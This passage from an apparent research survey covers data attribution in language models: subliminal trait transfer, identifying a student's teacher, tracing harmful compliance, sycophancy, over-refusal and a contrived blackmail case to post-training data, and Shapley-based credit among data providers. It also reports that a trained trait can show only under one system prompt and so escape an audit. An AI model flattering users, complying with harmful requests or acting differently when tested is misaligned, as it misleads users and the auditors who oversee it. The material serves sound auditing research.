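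Transfer is usually much weaker between different models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student that started from the same model and was trained on those answers gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%.

However, transfer can occur without a shared starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports many number-sequence experiments with 160-million-parameter Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control, by a median of 35.3 points over their matched control. When the two models had different random starting parameters and data orders in pretraining, only 19% did, by a median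 of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, but those include probabilities for animal names.

The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. They found it only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices whose "rank" limits how many directions the update can use. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that the effect is a LoRA artifact. After 25,800 examples, their students named cats 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA and 3% with full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning also transferred the preference with far more data. Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning too, so LoRA strengthens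 the effect but isn't required for it.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect of training on a student model can depend on the system prompt used to test it. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt. It did so 13.0% of the time with no system prompt and 0.9% of the time with the model's usual prompt. An auditor who tested only the usual prompt would have concluded that the training had no such effect.

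Some traits do not transfer at all. Blank and colleagues found that the steering vector failed to change the model's stated preference for four animals, including frogs and giraffes, and that students did not acquire those preferences either.

Preferences pass between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary prose. But Feng and colleagues report that later investigation found that such data keeps subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading it.

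### Identifying a student's teacher

The reverse problem is to identify which model wrote the data used to train a finished model. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on the outputs of five possible teacher models. Patterns of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, identified the right teacher better than text similarity or the probability each teacher gave to the trained model's text, neither of which was reliable. A classifier using these patterns was right 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing, although the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its results table. Ordinary word sequences did nearly as well on some datasets.

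An earlier version of the student makes the task much easier. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, score each candidate teacher by

$$\ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

where $y$ is text from that teacher, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses of the earlier version and the student on it. Suppose the student's loss is 1.0 on teacher A's text and 1.2 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's losses were 1.1 and 1.8. The student finds A's text easier to predict, but it has improved by only 0.1 on that text and by 0.6 on B's, so B is the likelier teacher.

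With four candidates, this score identified the teacher of all 19 students in the controlled tests. The student's loss alone identified the teacher for under a third of the students taught by Llama and for none of those taught by Qwen or GPT-OSS. The method also worked on publicly released models, including those that DeepSeek distilled from R1. But it requires access to token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student, and the tests covered only cases where a single teacher was used in the last stage of training.

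Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, remove some of these requirements with SCOUT, a method that uses only current output text and does not have to name a teacher. They found that a teacher's sentence patterns persisted through later preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

### A trace is not a cause

Identifying the teacher shows that its text probably reached the student, perhaps through another model trained on the teacher's outputs, but not that the teacher caused a particular behaviour. For example, a student may copy Mistral's sentence patterns while giving wrong medical answers that it learned in pretraining. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each sentence of a distilled model's reasoning is under the teacher and under the student before distillation. A sentence that is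 likely only under the teacher is better evidence of what the student learned, but it doesn't show that the final answer depended on that sentence.

Even a real pattern in the training data may have no effect on behaviour. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) used a classifier to detect a signal in synthetic training data, then found no measurable sign that models trained on the data relied on the signal.

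Testing whether the generator caused a behaviour requires changing the generator and keeping the rest of the training the same. *Beyond Owls* trained a second student with the same 11,000 prompts, settings and seed, but took the answers from the original model instead of the letter-counting teacher. The second student's letter counting did not improve, so the first student's gain came from the teacher's training rather than from the prompts or the fine-tuning. An outside auditor can rarely repeat this test, because it requires the student's starting model, the prompts and a comparable generator without the suspected trait.

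## Which part of a post-training mixture caused a behaviour?

Removing a dataset from post-training usually weakens the skill it was meant to teach and changes little else. Broad habits such as flattery are harder to trace, because many parts of the mixture can produce them and the model may already have learned them in pretraining. Methods that compare gradients match training data to a test largely by answer format, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that the data taught the skill being tested.

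### What counts as a component

Open recipes usually divide post-training into three stages. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, the model trains on prompts with example answers, and the loss is usually computed only on the answers. A component is a dataset of these examples, such as solved mathematics problems or refusals of dangerous requests.

In preference tuning, each prompt comes with a better answer (the chosen one) and a worse answer (the rejected one). A common method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, gives an answer $y$ the implicit reward

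$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the update. Training raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, so the model learns from the difference between them. A component can be a set of pairs, the models that wrote the answers, or the rule for deciding which answer is better.

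In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or another model grades them. A component of the mixture is a set of prompts and its grading rule. The answers change as the model changes, so an attribution method has no fixed text to score.

### Why credit is harder to assign

Later training stages can hide or reverse the effects of earlier ones. Ettinger and colleagues published scores after each stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. The last column gives scores from the same reinforcement learning run after 2,300 steps instead of 750.

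| Benchmark | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Preference tuning raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then erased the gain. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss both changes. The 7-billion-parameter model also became worse at following precise instructions during preference tuning, but its chat score rose slightly during reinforcement learning. These two benchmarks are among the noisiest that Ettinger and colleagues used, with standard deviations of about 1 point between runs, but the main changes at 32 billion parameters are several times larger.

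The stages also interact. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more after preference tuning than directly after SFT, so its effect depends on which training came before it.

Pretraining can matter more than any post-training dataset. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After training on the same SFT mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on the MATH benchmark and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. The 17.9-point gap is more than twice the effect of removing all the mathematics data from the mixture.

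### Removing one dataset at a time

The Tülu 3 paper removed four groups of SFT data, one at a time, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. One group, WildChat, contains real conversations between users and GPT-4. Another, the persona data, contains mathematics, coding and precise-instruction prompts that a language model wrote for different imagined characters.

| Data removed | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety | Average of 12 scores |
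|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 60.1 |
| WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 58.9 |
| Safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics data | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 58.2 |

The largest changes were the expected ones. Leaving out the persona data lowered the model's score for following precise instructions by 19.2 points, and leaving out the safety data lowered its safety score by 18.4. Most other scores changed by less than 3 points.

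WildChat improved the quality of chat answers but lowered the safety score by 2.1 points. The persona data lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by the same amount. Differences this small could be noise, and we can't rule that out because the developers do not report how much each benchmark varies between seeds. But five runs on the full mixture had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so the falls in the last column are probably real.

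The persona data included about 220,000 mathematics problems, yet removing it lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points. The paper's text also reports a drop on GSM8K, but its table shows a small rise. Removing all the mathematics data did far more harm, so other mathematics data probably made up for the missing persona problems. An auditor who tested only the persona set could wrongly conclude that mathematics data hardly mattered.

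### Unsafe answers and refusals

Developers build these datasets to teach particular skills, but preference data can also teach unintended behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied an example in Olmo 2 7B. After preference tuning, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. It complied 95% of the time when asked for false information about a competitor in at most 50 words. It refused the same request without the word limit, and the SFT model refused both versions.

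They traced the change with a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a behaviour. To build it, they took 150 such requests, subtracted the activations on the SFT model's answer from those on the preference-tuned model's answer, and averaged the differences. For each training pair, they then subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen answer, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

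Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the preference tuning:

- Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%.
- Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss on GSM8K.
- Removing every pair with an answer from any of four generator models, out of 20, reduced them by 84%.

The probe did better than LESS and a language-model judge when 30,000 pairs were removed, but worse than both when the fewest pairs were removed. The 84% figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from four ranking methods, each of which picked a different set of four generators.

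Other preference data from Ai2 had a similar problem. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on the preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 improved general performance but made models more willing to answer certain harmful requests. According to Ai2, the same work also found a change that few auditors would have thought to test for, which was that Olmo became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

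Evidence that individual SFT examples cause excessive refusals is weaker. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 200 examples, half of them refusals. They flagged examples that seemed to affect the wrong internal features, such as a refusal that mainly discouraged answering harmless questions. Removing the flagged examples that a human reviewer judged misaligned raised accuracy on 200 test prompts from 79.5% to 84.0%, a gain of nine prompts. Using an automatic rule gained only one. The model had scored 85.0% before this fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they used one seed and did not compare the result with removing random examples.

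### Flattery without flattering examples

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than be accurate. Researchers have often blamed human preferences for it, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only a limited bias in three preference datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreement was appropriate.

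Two studies disagree about which post-training stage is responsible for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage. On every benchmark, the SFT model already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's sycophancy score, and preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference tuning more than doubled sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B, which both studies tested.

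| Test of Olmo 3 7B | Pretrained | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: abandons a correct answer (%) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Yang: agrees with the user's opinion (%) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Yang: flatters in personal advice (%) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Blank: abandons a correct answer (%) | – | 12 | 32 | About the same |

Differences in the tests probably explain much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues challenged answers to mathematics and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some containing citations. The SFT model gave in so often that its score could not have doubled. Blank and colleagues used shorter challenges and included only questions that every model had first answered correctly.

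Yang and colleagues' results also do not show that SFT caused the sycophancy. On the first test, SFT reduced it in all three families, although the pretrained models' higher scores may reflect inconsistency rather than sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against an internal direction for sycophancy and found that the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. They describe this as suggestive, since they did not retrain the models without those datasets.

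Blank and colleagues retrained on separate parts of Olmo 3's preference data. About half of the data came from delta learning, in which a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Most of the rest consisted of answers from many models, judged by GPT-4.1. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 35%, while training on the judged pairs produced less than half the increase of the full dataset. Reversing the labels on the delta-learning pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%.

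The pairs themselves looked harmless. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a wrong correction. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). The important difference was between the models that generated the answers. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on different pairs of generators. For each pair, they divided the sycophancy rate of the generator that wrote the chosen answers by that of the generator that wrote the rejected ones. The students were more sycophantic when this ratio was higher, and its logarithm explained 76% of the variance in their sycophancy. As in the earlier case of traits inherited from a teacher model, comparing generators revealed a cause that reading the examples did not.

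Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's probe method to remove up to 60,000 individual pairs, but sycophancy did not fall. At least 65,000 delta-learning pairs remained, and about 75,000 randomly chosen ones were enough to produce the original level of sycophancy. The test therefore shows that the effect is spread across many pairs, but not that every pair contributes equally.

### When removing the data changes nothing

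In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits from a model trained with a small-scale version of Olmo 3's SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 examples with probes, a language-model judge, EK-FAC and other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing random examples.

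Even seemingly obvious causes were not necessary for the behaviour. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not reduce how often the model used such phrasing. Deleting all bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned many of these habits as part of a general assistant style, which SFT brought out. As evidence, training on coding problems alone also produced the habits, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker and refusals did not increase. Refusals returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data.

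Part of the measured change may be due to the model becoming better at answering, since a model that rambles is unlikely to present both sides of an argument. Before SFT, only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% afterwards.

The attribution methods can, however, find a concentrated cause. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest reduced this rate to zero, and removing those that probes ranked highest reduced it to 2.7%. EK-FAC's ranking reduced it only to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from random removal.

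Replacing answers can reveal causes that removing data misses. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 Olmo prompts, with answers from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Olmo's original training data. The model often doubted that the year was 2026 when trained on Gemini's answers, but did so much less often when trained on Olmo's.

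The researchers then focused on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced the confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. Dropping the 734 prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect. They found a similar pattern for blackmail in a contrived test, using 540 prompts that led to role-play.

Removing the most direct examples of a behaviour can have almost no effect, because other Gemini answers can produce the same behaviour. Even then, replacing those examples with data from another model can have a large effect, because the new data counteracts the behaviour.

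### Choosing instruction data with LESS

Instead of removing data, a developer can use attribution scores to choose it. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed a widely used method for choosing instruction data that should improve a particular ability. It needs only a few examples of the target task:

1. Fine-tune a model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each.
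2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that each training example would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the average gradient of the target examples for each subtask, and compress it in the same way.
4. Score each training example by its similarity to the target, keep its best score over the subtasks, and select the top 5%.

For a target $q$, the score of training example $z$ is

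$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is checkpoint $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, and $\Gamma$ is the update direction that the Adam optimiser computes from $z$. LESS uses cosine similarity to stop short answers from dominating. It averages the gradient over an answer's tokens, and these averages tend to be larger for short answers.

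Xia and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 examples, with MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and TydiQA (questions in nine languages) as targets. Across three models, training on this 5% beat training on a random 5% in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, though they describe the gains as 2 to 5 points in the paper's text. It also beat training on the full dataset in five of the nine.

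*LESS: Selecting Influential Data for Targeted Instruction Tuning* argues that its method, LESS, finds data that requires the same kind of reasoning as the target task. For a Bengali question about a passage, text-matching methods returned Bengali examples of other tasks, while LESS returned an English question about a passage. But the two questions also shared an answer format, a short phrase taken from the text, so the example does not show which similarity mattered.

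Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS ignores redundancy between examples and that lower loss does not always mean better answers. In the retraining tests by Sun and colleagues described earlier, LESS averaged a linear datamodeling score of only 0.16.

### Does gradient similarity reflect the task or the answer format?

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated task from format by rewriting the same questions. They used five benchmarks covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They gave each benchmark seven answer formats in three classes:

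- true/false and yes/no;
- four options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4;
- JSON, a structured text format used by programs.

This produced 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each dataset. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from the model's internal representation, so that shared answer words could not directly create similarity. They then averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

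Noisy gradients make this average too low, and some datasets are noisier than others. Suppose each normalised gradient in dataset $A$ combines a direction shared by the whole dataset with independent noise. Let $c_A$ be the average cosine between two different examples in $A$, and $\hat c(A,B)$ the average between examples from $A$ and $B$. Noise then shrinks the similarity of the shared directions by a factor of $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, so the corrected value is

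$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}$$

For example, if the averages within the two datasets are 0.09 and 0.16, the factor is 0.12, and a measured similarity of 0.048 becomes 0.4.

Datasets with different tasks but the same format class had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. The same questions in different format classes had a similarity of about 0.0, no higher than datasets that shared neither task nor format class. A mathematics problem with options A–D therefore resembled a trivia question with options A–D more than it resembled the same problem with a true/false answer. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training.

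Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected in Xia and colleagues' experiments. For MMLU, which uses lettered options, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool. For BBH, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, or 1.7 times under a broader definition. For TydiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

These ratios can make the bias look larger than it is. Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so even at 3.7 times that share they were about 3% of the data selected for MMLU. LESS also heavily under-selected long answers for MMLU, which affected far more of the selection.

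Kim and colleagues concede that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores. A model may need practice at answering with a single letter, and a developer who wants a higher MMLU score may not care whether the gain comes from format or knowledge. Their results cast doubt on the claim that LESS recognises reasoning skills, but not on the gains that Xia and colleagues measured.

The experiment may also understate how much gradients reflect the task in ordinary instruction data, because Kim and colleagues' seven formats did not include worked solutions. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains many tokens about mathematics, which an answer of "B" lacks.

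The bias is a serious problem for whole datasets because averaging does not remove it when all the examples share it. A multiple-choice trivia dataset could get credit for a model's mathematics score just because the mathematics test is also multiple-choice. An auditor can check for this by rewriting the test in another format and seeing whether the same datasets still rank highest.

*Concept Influence* (2026) tries to reduce such surface matching by replacing the test example with an internal direction that represents a concept, such as malice. It reports that, in one experiment, a model fine-tuned on a full dataset of insecure code had an "evil" score of about 1%, while a model fine-tuned on only the most influential 10–20% of the data scored about 10%. Several attribution methods produced such increases, so the result is not specific to concept directions. A direction can also carry a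 format bias if the examples used to find it share a format.

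## How can credit be divided among data providers?

The most common rule for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each provider adds over every order in which the providers could join. It gives equal credit to providers with identical data and distributes the whole benefit, but a company can get more credit by registering the same data under two names. Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every combination of providers' data. Faster estimates have matched the exact values closely in some small tests, but these estimates can change with the training procedure, and dishonest providers can inflate them.

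### Training together without sharing data

Much of the research on dividing credit concerns federated learning, in which several data owners train one model without handing over their data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters, called an update.
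3. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data, and adds the result to the model.
4. The server and participants repeat these steps for many rounds.

The participants in federated learning may be competitors. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project run by rival pharmaceutical companies. A company with good data may refuse to join unless its reward reflects what it contributes. Contribution scores can also help the group detect participants who send harmful updates, or who contribute nothing and still use the finished model. The server can't inspect the data, so it must rely on the updates or on what participants report about themselves.

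### The Shapley value

Suppose providers A and B hold identical data, which raises a benchmark score by 20 points whether one or both of them contribute it. Provider C's data also raises the score by 20 points on its own. All three together raise it by 30 points, because C's data partly overlaps with theirs.

Removing one provider at a time gives A and B a score of 0 each, since either can replace the other, and gives C a score of 10. These scores add up to only a third of the total benefit. A provider's Shapley value is the average increase in benefit when it joins, taken over all six orders in which the three providers can join.

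| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 8.33 | 8.33 | 13.33 |

For $N$ providers, let $v(S)$ be the benefit of training on the data of group $S$. Provider $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

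where the sum covers every group that does not include $i$, and the weights make every group size count equally. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the benefit of training on everyone's data.
- **Symmetry:** two providers that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- **Null player:** a provider that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
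- **Additivity:** if the benefit is the sum of two measures, such as scores on two tests, each provider's value is the sum of its values on the two.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the Shapley value's uniqueness removes the ambiguity about which attribution framework to use, but this is true only for someone who accepts all four axioms.

Run-to-run noise also affects the split. If each measured benefit has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the error in A's Shapley value has a standard deviation of about $0.67s$, compared with $1.41s$ for its leave-one-out score. The Shapley value is less noisy because it averages several comparisons, but it requires seven trained models instead of four. The difference between A's and B's values still has a standard deviation of $s$, so two providers with identical data would get different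 payments.

### Copies and extra accounts

If A and B are really one company, registering once would give it 15 and C 15. Registering twice raises the company's total to 16.67 without adding any data. With $k$ identical accounts, C's value is $10 + 10/(k+1)$, so nine accounts would give the company 19 and leave C with 11. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) suggests that the Shapley value's fairness properties are particularly important when participants might join several times or inflate their data. In this example, those properties do not stop the company from profiting by joining several times.

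The gain comes from copying the data, and splitting the data can reduce the company's total. If the company splits its data into two halves that are useless without each other, its total falls from 15 to 13.33, because C now adds 20 points in two thirds of the orders.

Changing the weights can remove the incentive to open a second account. Data Banzhaf, which Deng and colleagues place in the same family of methods, weights every group equally instead of every group size. A and B then get 7.5 each, so the company gets 15 with either one or two accounts. But C gets 12.5, so the three values total only 27.5. Scaling them up to distribute all 30 points raises the company's total with two accounts to 16.4, which restores the incentive.

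The Banzhaf value satisfies every Shapley axiom except efficiency. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2021) that the other three axioms determine the Shapley value up to a constant.

The benefits $v(S)$ are the same whether A and B are two accounts owned by one dishonest company or two honest companies with the same data, so payments based only on these benefits must be the same too. A federation would have to check who owns each account or look for duplicates, which is difficult when the data is private.

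### Estimating Shapley values from updates

Exact Shapley values for ten participants require training on each of the 1,023 possible groups. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), which studies federated learning without a central server, therefore limited its comparison with reference values to eight participants and ten rounds.

Per-round methods avoid retraining. After each round, the server can estimate the model $M_S$ that a group $S$ would have produced by averaging only that group's updates:

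$$M_S = M + \sum_{i\in S}\frac{|D_i|}{|D_S|}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $M$ is the model at the start of the round, $\Delta_i$ is participant $i$'s update, $|D_i|$ is the size of its dataset and $|D_S|$ is the size of the group's combined data. The server tests these models, calculates Shapley values for the round and adds them up over all rounds. The participants do no extra training. However, each round starts from a model already trained on everyone's data, so the result can differ from that of retraining without a participant.

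Testing the models took about 98.5% of the time in a simple version of this method. GTG-Shapley reduces the number of tests in three ways. It skips rounds in which the model barely improves, and it stops working through an order once the remaining participants can add little. It also rotates which participants come first, because those who join early get most of the credit and random orders could favour some participants.

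Liu and colleagues compared GTG-Shapley's estimates with Shapley values computed by retraining, using ten participants classifying handwritten digits. When all participants had similar data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the next fastest method. Its estimates were within 0.01 of the exact values in four of five settings, including those with mislabelled or noisy images. The exception was the setting in which most of each participant's images showed just two of the ten digits, which is worrying because real hospitals or companies often hold different kinds of data.

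When the server uses only some participants in each round to save communication, a simple per-round method gives the others zero for that round. Participants with identical data can therefore receive different scores. Fan and colleagues gave two of ten participants identical data and had the server choose three participants at random in each of ten rounds. In 65% of runs, the two participants' scores differed by more than half of the larger score.

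Fan and colleagues estimate the missing results. They arrange the benefits in a table with a row for each round and a column for each possible group. Results change gradually between rounds, and groups with similar data have similar results, so a few underlying patterns can describe most of the table. The method fills the gaps with matrix completion, a technique that recommender systems use to predict missing ratings. It needs at least one round in which everyone takes part. On four datasets, it gave the identical participants more similar scores. However, Fan and colleagues judged its accuracy against the complete table of per-round results, not against retraining.

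Per-round Shapley values also require the server to see each participant's update, which some federations prevent with encryption. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes scores that work without this access and need far fewer group comparisons. The scores ranked participants in largely the same order as per-round Shapley values and correlated highly with Shapley values from retraining.

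### Whether different scores agree

Shapley estimates agree much less with scores based on gradient similarity. Pejo and colleagues compared GTG-Shapley with a method that scores each participant by the cosine similarity between its update and the combined update. The table shows each participant's share of the credit in an image-classification task, averaged over ten runs.

| Participant | Share of data (%) | Cosine similarity (%) | GTG-Shapley (%) |
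|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 21.9 |

The similarity score closely followed how much data each participant had, partly because the server gives participants with more data more weight in the average, which makes the average resemble their updates. GTG-Shapley gave every participant nearly the same credit. The experiment does not show which split was closer to retrained Shapley values, because Pejo and colleagues did not compare either score with them.

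In another test, the participants had equal amounts of data, but the share of random labels ranged from 0% to 100%. The similarity score ranked the participants correctly, though it still gave 17.3% of the credit to the one whose labels were all random. GTG-Shapley gave that participant 18.9% and the one with clean labels 20.3%. Its highest score, 21.8%, went to a participant with 75% random labels. These scores varied by several points between runs, so the ranking was mostly noise.

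The server's method of combining updates also affects the split. Geimer, Fiz and State tested eight methods in more than 20,000 training runs, with three or five participants. Changing the method could shift one participant's share by as much as 50% of the total reward. No method was consistently the most accurate, but the researchers measured accuracy by how closely the scores matched dataset sizes. This is a poor standard because it would give A and B full credit for duplicate data. Dataset size also did not predict influence in the crowdworker study described earlier.

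*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) is meant to stabilise the scores by choosing one of five combining methods at random in each round and averaging them over 30 training runs. In 94% of 324 scenarios, its scores varied less between runs than those from eight fixed methods. Some of this improvement follows from the design, because every run mixes the same five methods. The averages were also closer to dataset size in 85% of scenarios, but this is again weak evidence about the effect of removing a participant.

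Thirty runs is a lot for a small federation. Three participants can form only seven groups, so thirty runs are enough to train a model on each group's data four times and estimate the Shapley values directly.

### Dishonest participants

A participant can also design its update to earn a high score. Pejo and colleagues tested this with five participants and a small dataset for predicting people's incomes. The attacker adjusted its update to perform as well as possible on the server's test data. When all participants had similar data, this raised the attacker's average GTG-Shapley score by 76% to 160% in the individual rounds tested.

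The attack assumes the attacker knows the full test set and sees the other participants' updates before sending its own. Another attack, which lowered a chosen rival's score, needed only 1–3% of the test set. Pejo and colleagues point out that an update designed to raise the attacker's own score also improves the shared model. But fitting the test set may not help on new data, so the attacker could get paid for an improvement that users never see. Keeping the test set secret would make cheating harder, but would also make it harder for honest participants to check their scores.

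### Credit within one training run

A language-model developer usually has all the data in one place but can't afford to retrain for every group of providers. Wang, Mittal and colleagues instead calculate Shapley values for each training step. They ask how much the loss on a validation text would have changed if the step had used only some of the examples in its batch. When steps are small, the examples' effects nearly add up, and the value of example $z$ is approximately

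$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_z(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and the sum covers the steps that used $z$. A positive value means that the example lowered the validation loss. A provider's value is the sum over its examples.

This is also the ideal form of TracIn. If effects add up, an example contributes the same amount in every order, so averaging over orders changes nothing. The Shapley value then justifies the score but adds no information about interactions.

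Dividing documents between accounts does not change a provider's total credit under this formula. Submitting the same document twice probably increases it, at least until the model has learned the document and its gradient shrinks. Wang and colleagues add a second-order term that makes similar examples share credit, but only when they are in the same batch. The first-order formula's error for one step was generally below 10%, so the second-order term may remove little of the extra credit for duplicates.

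They tested the method by training GPT-2 small on the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The first-order version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version about twice as long. When the validation text was about mathematics, research papers from arXiv got far more credit than their share of the data. The value of general web pages was positive at first, then turned negative and ended near zero.

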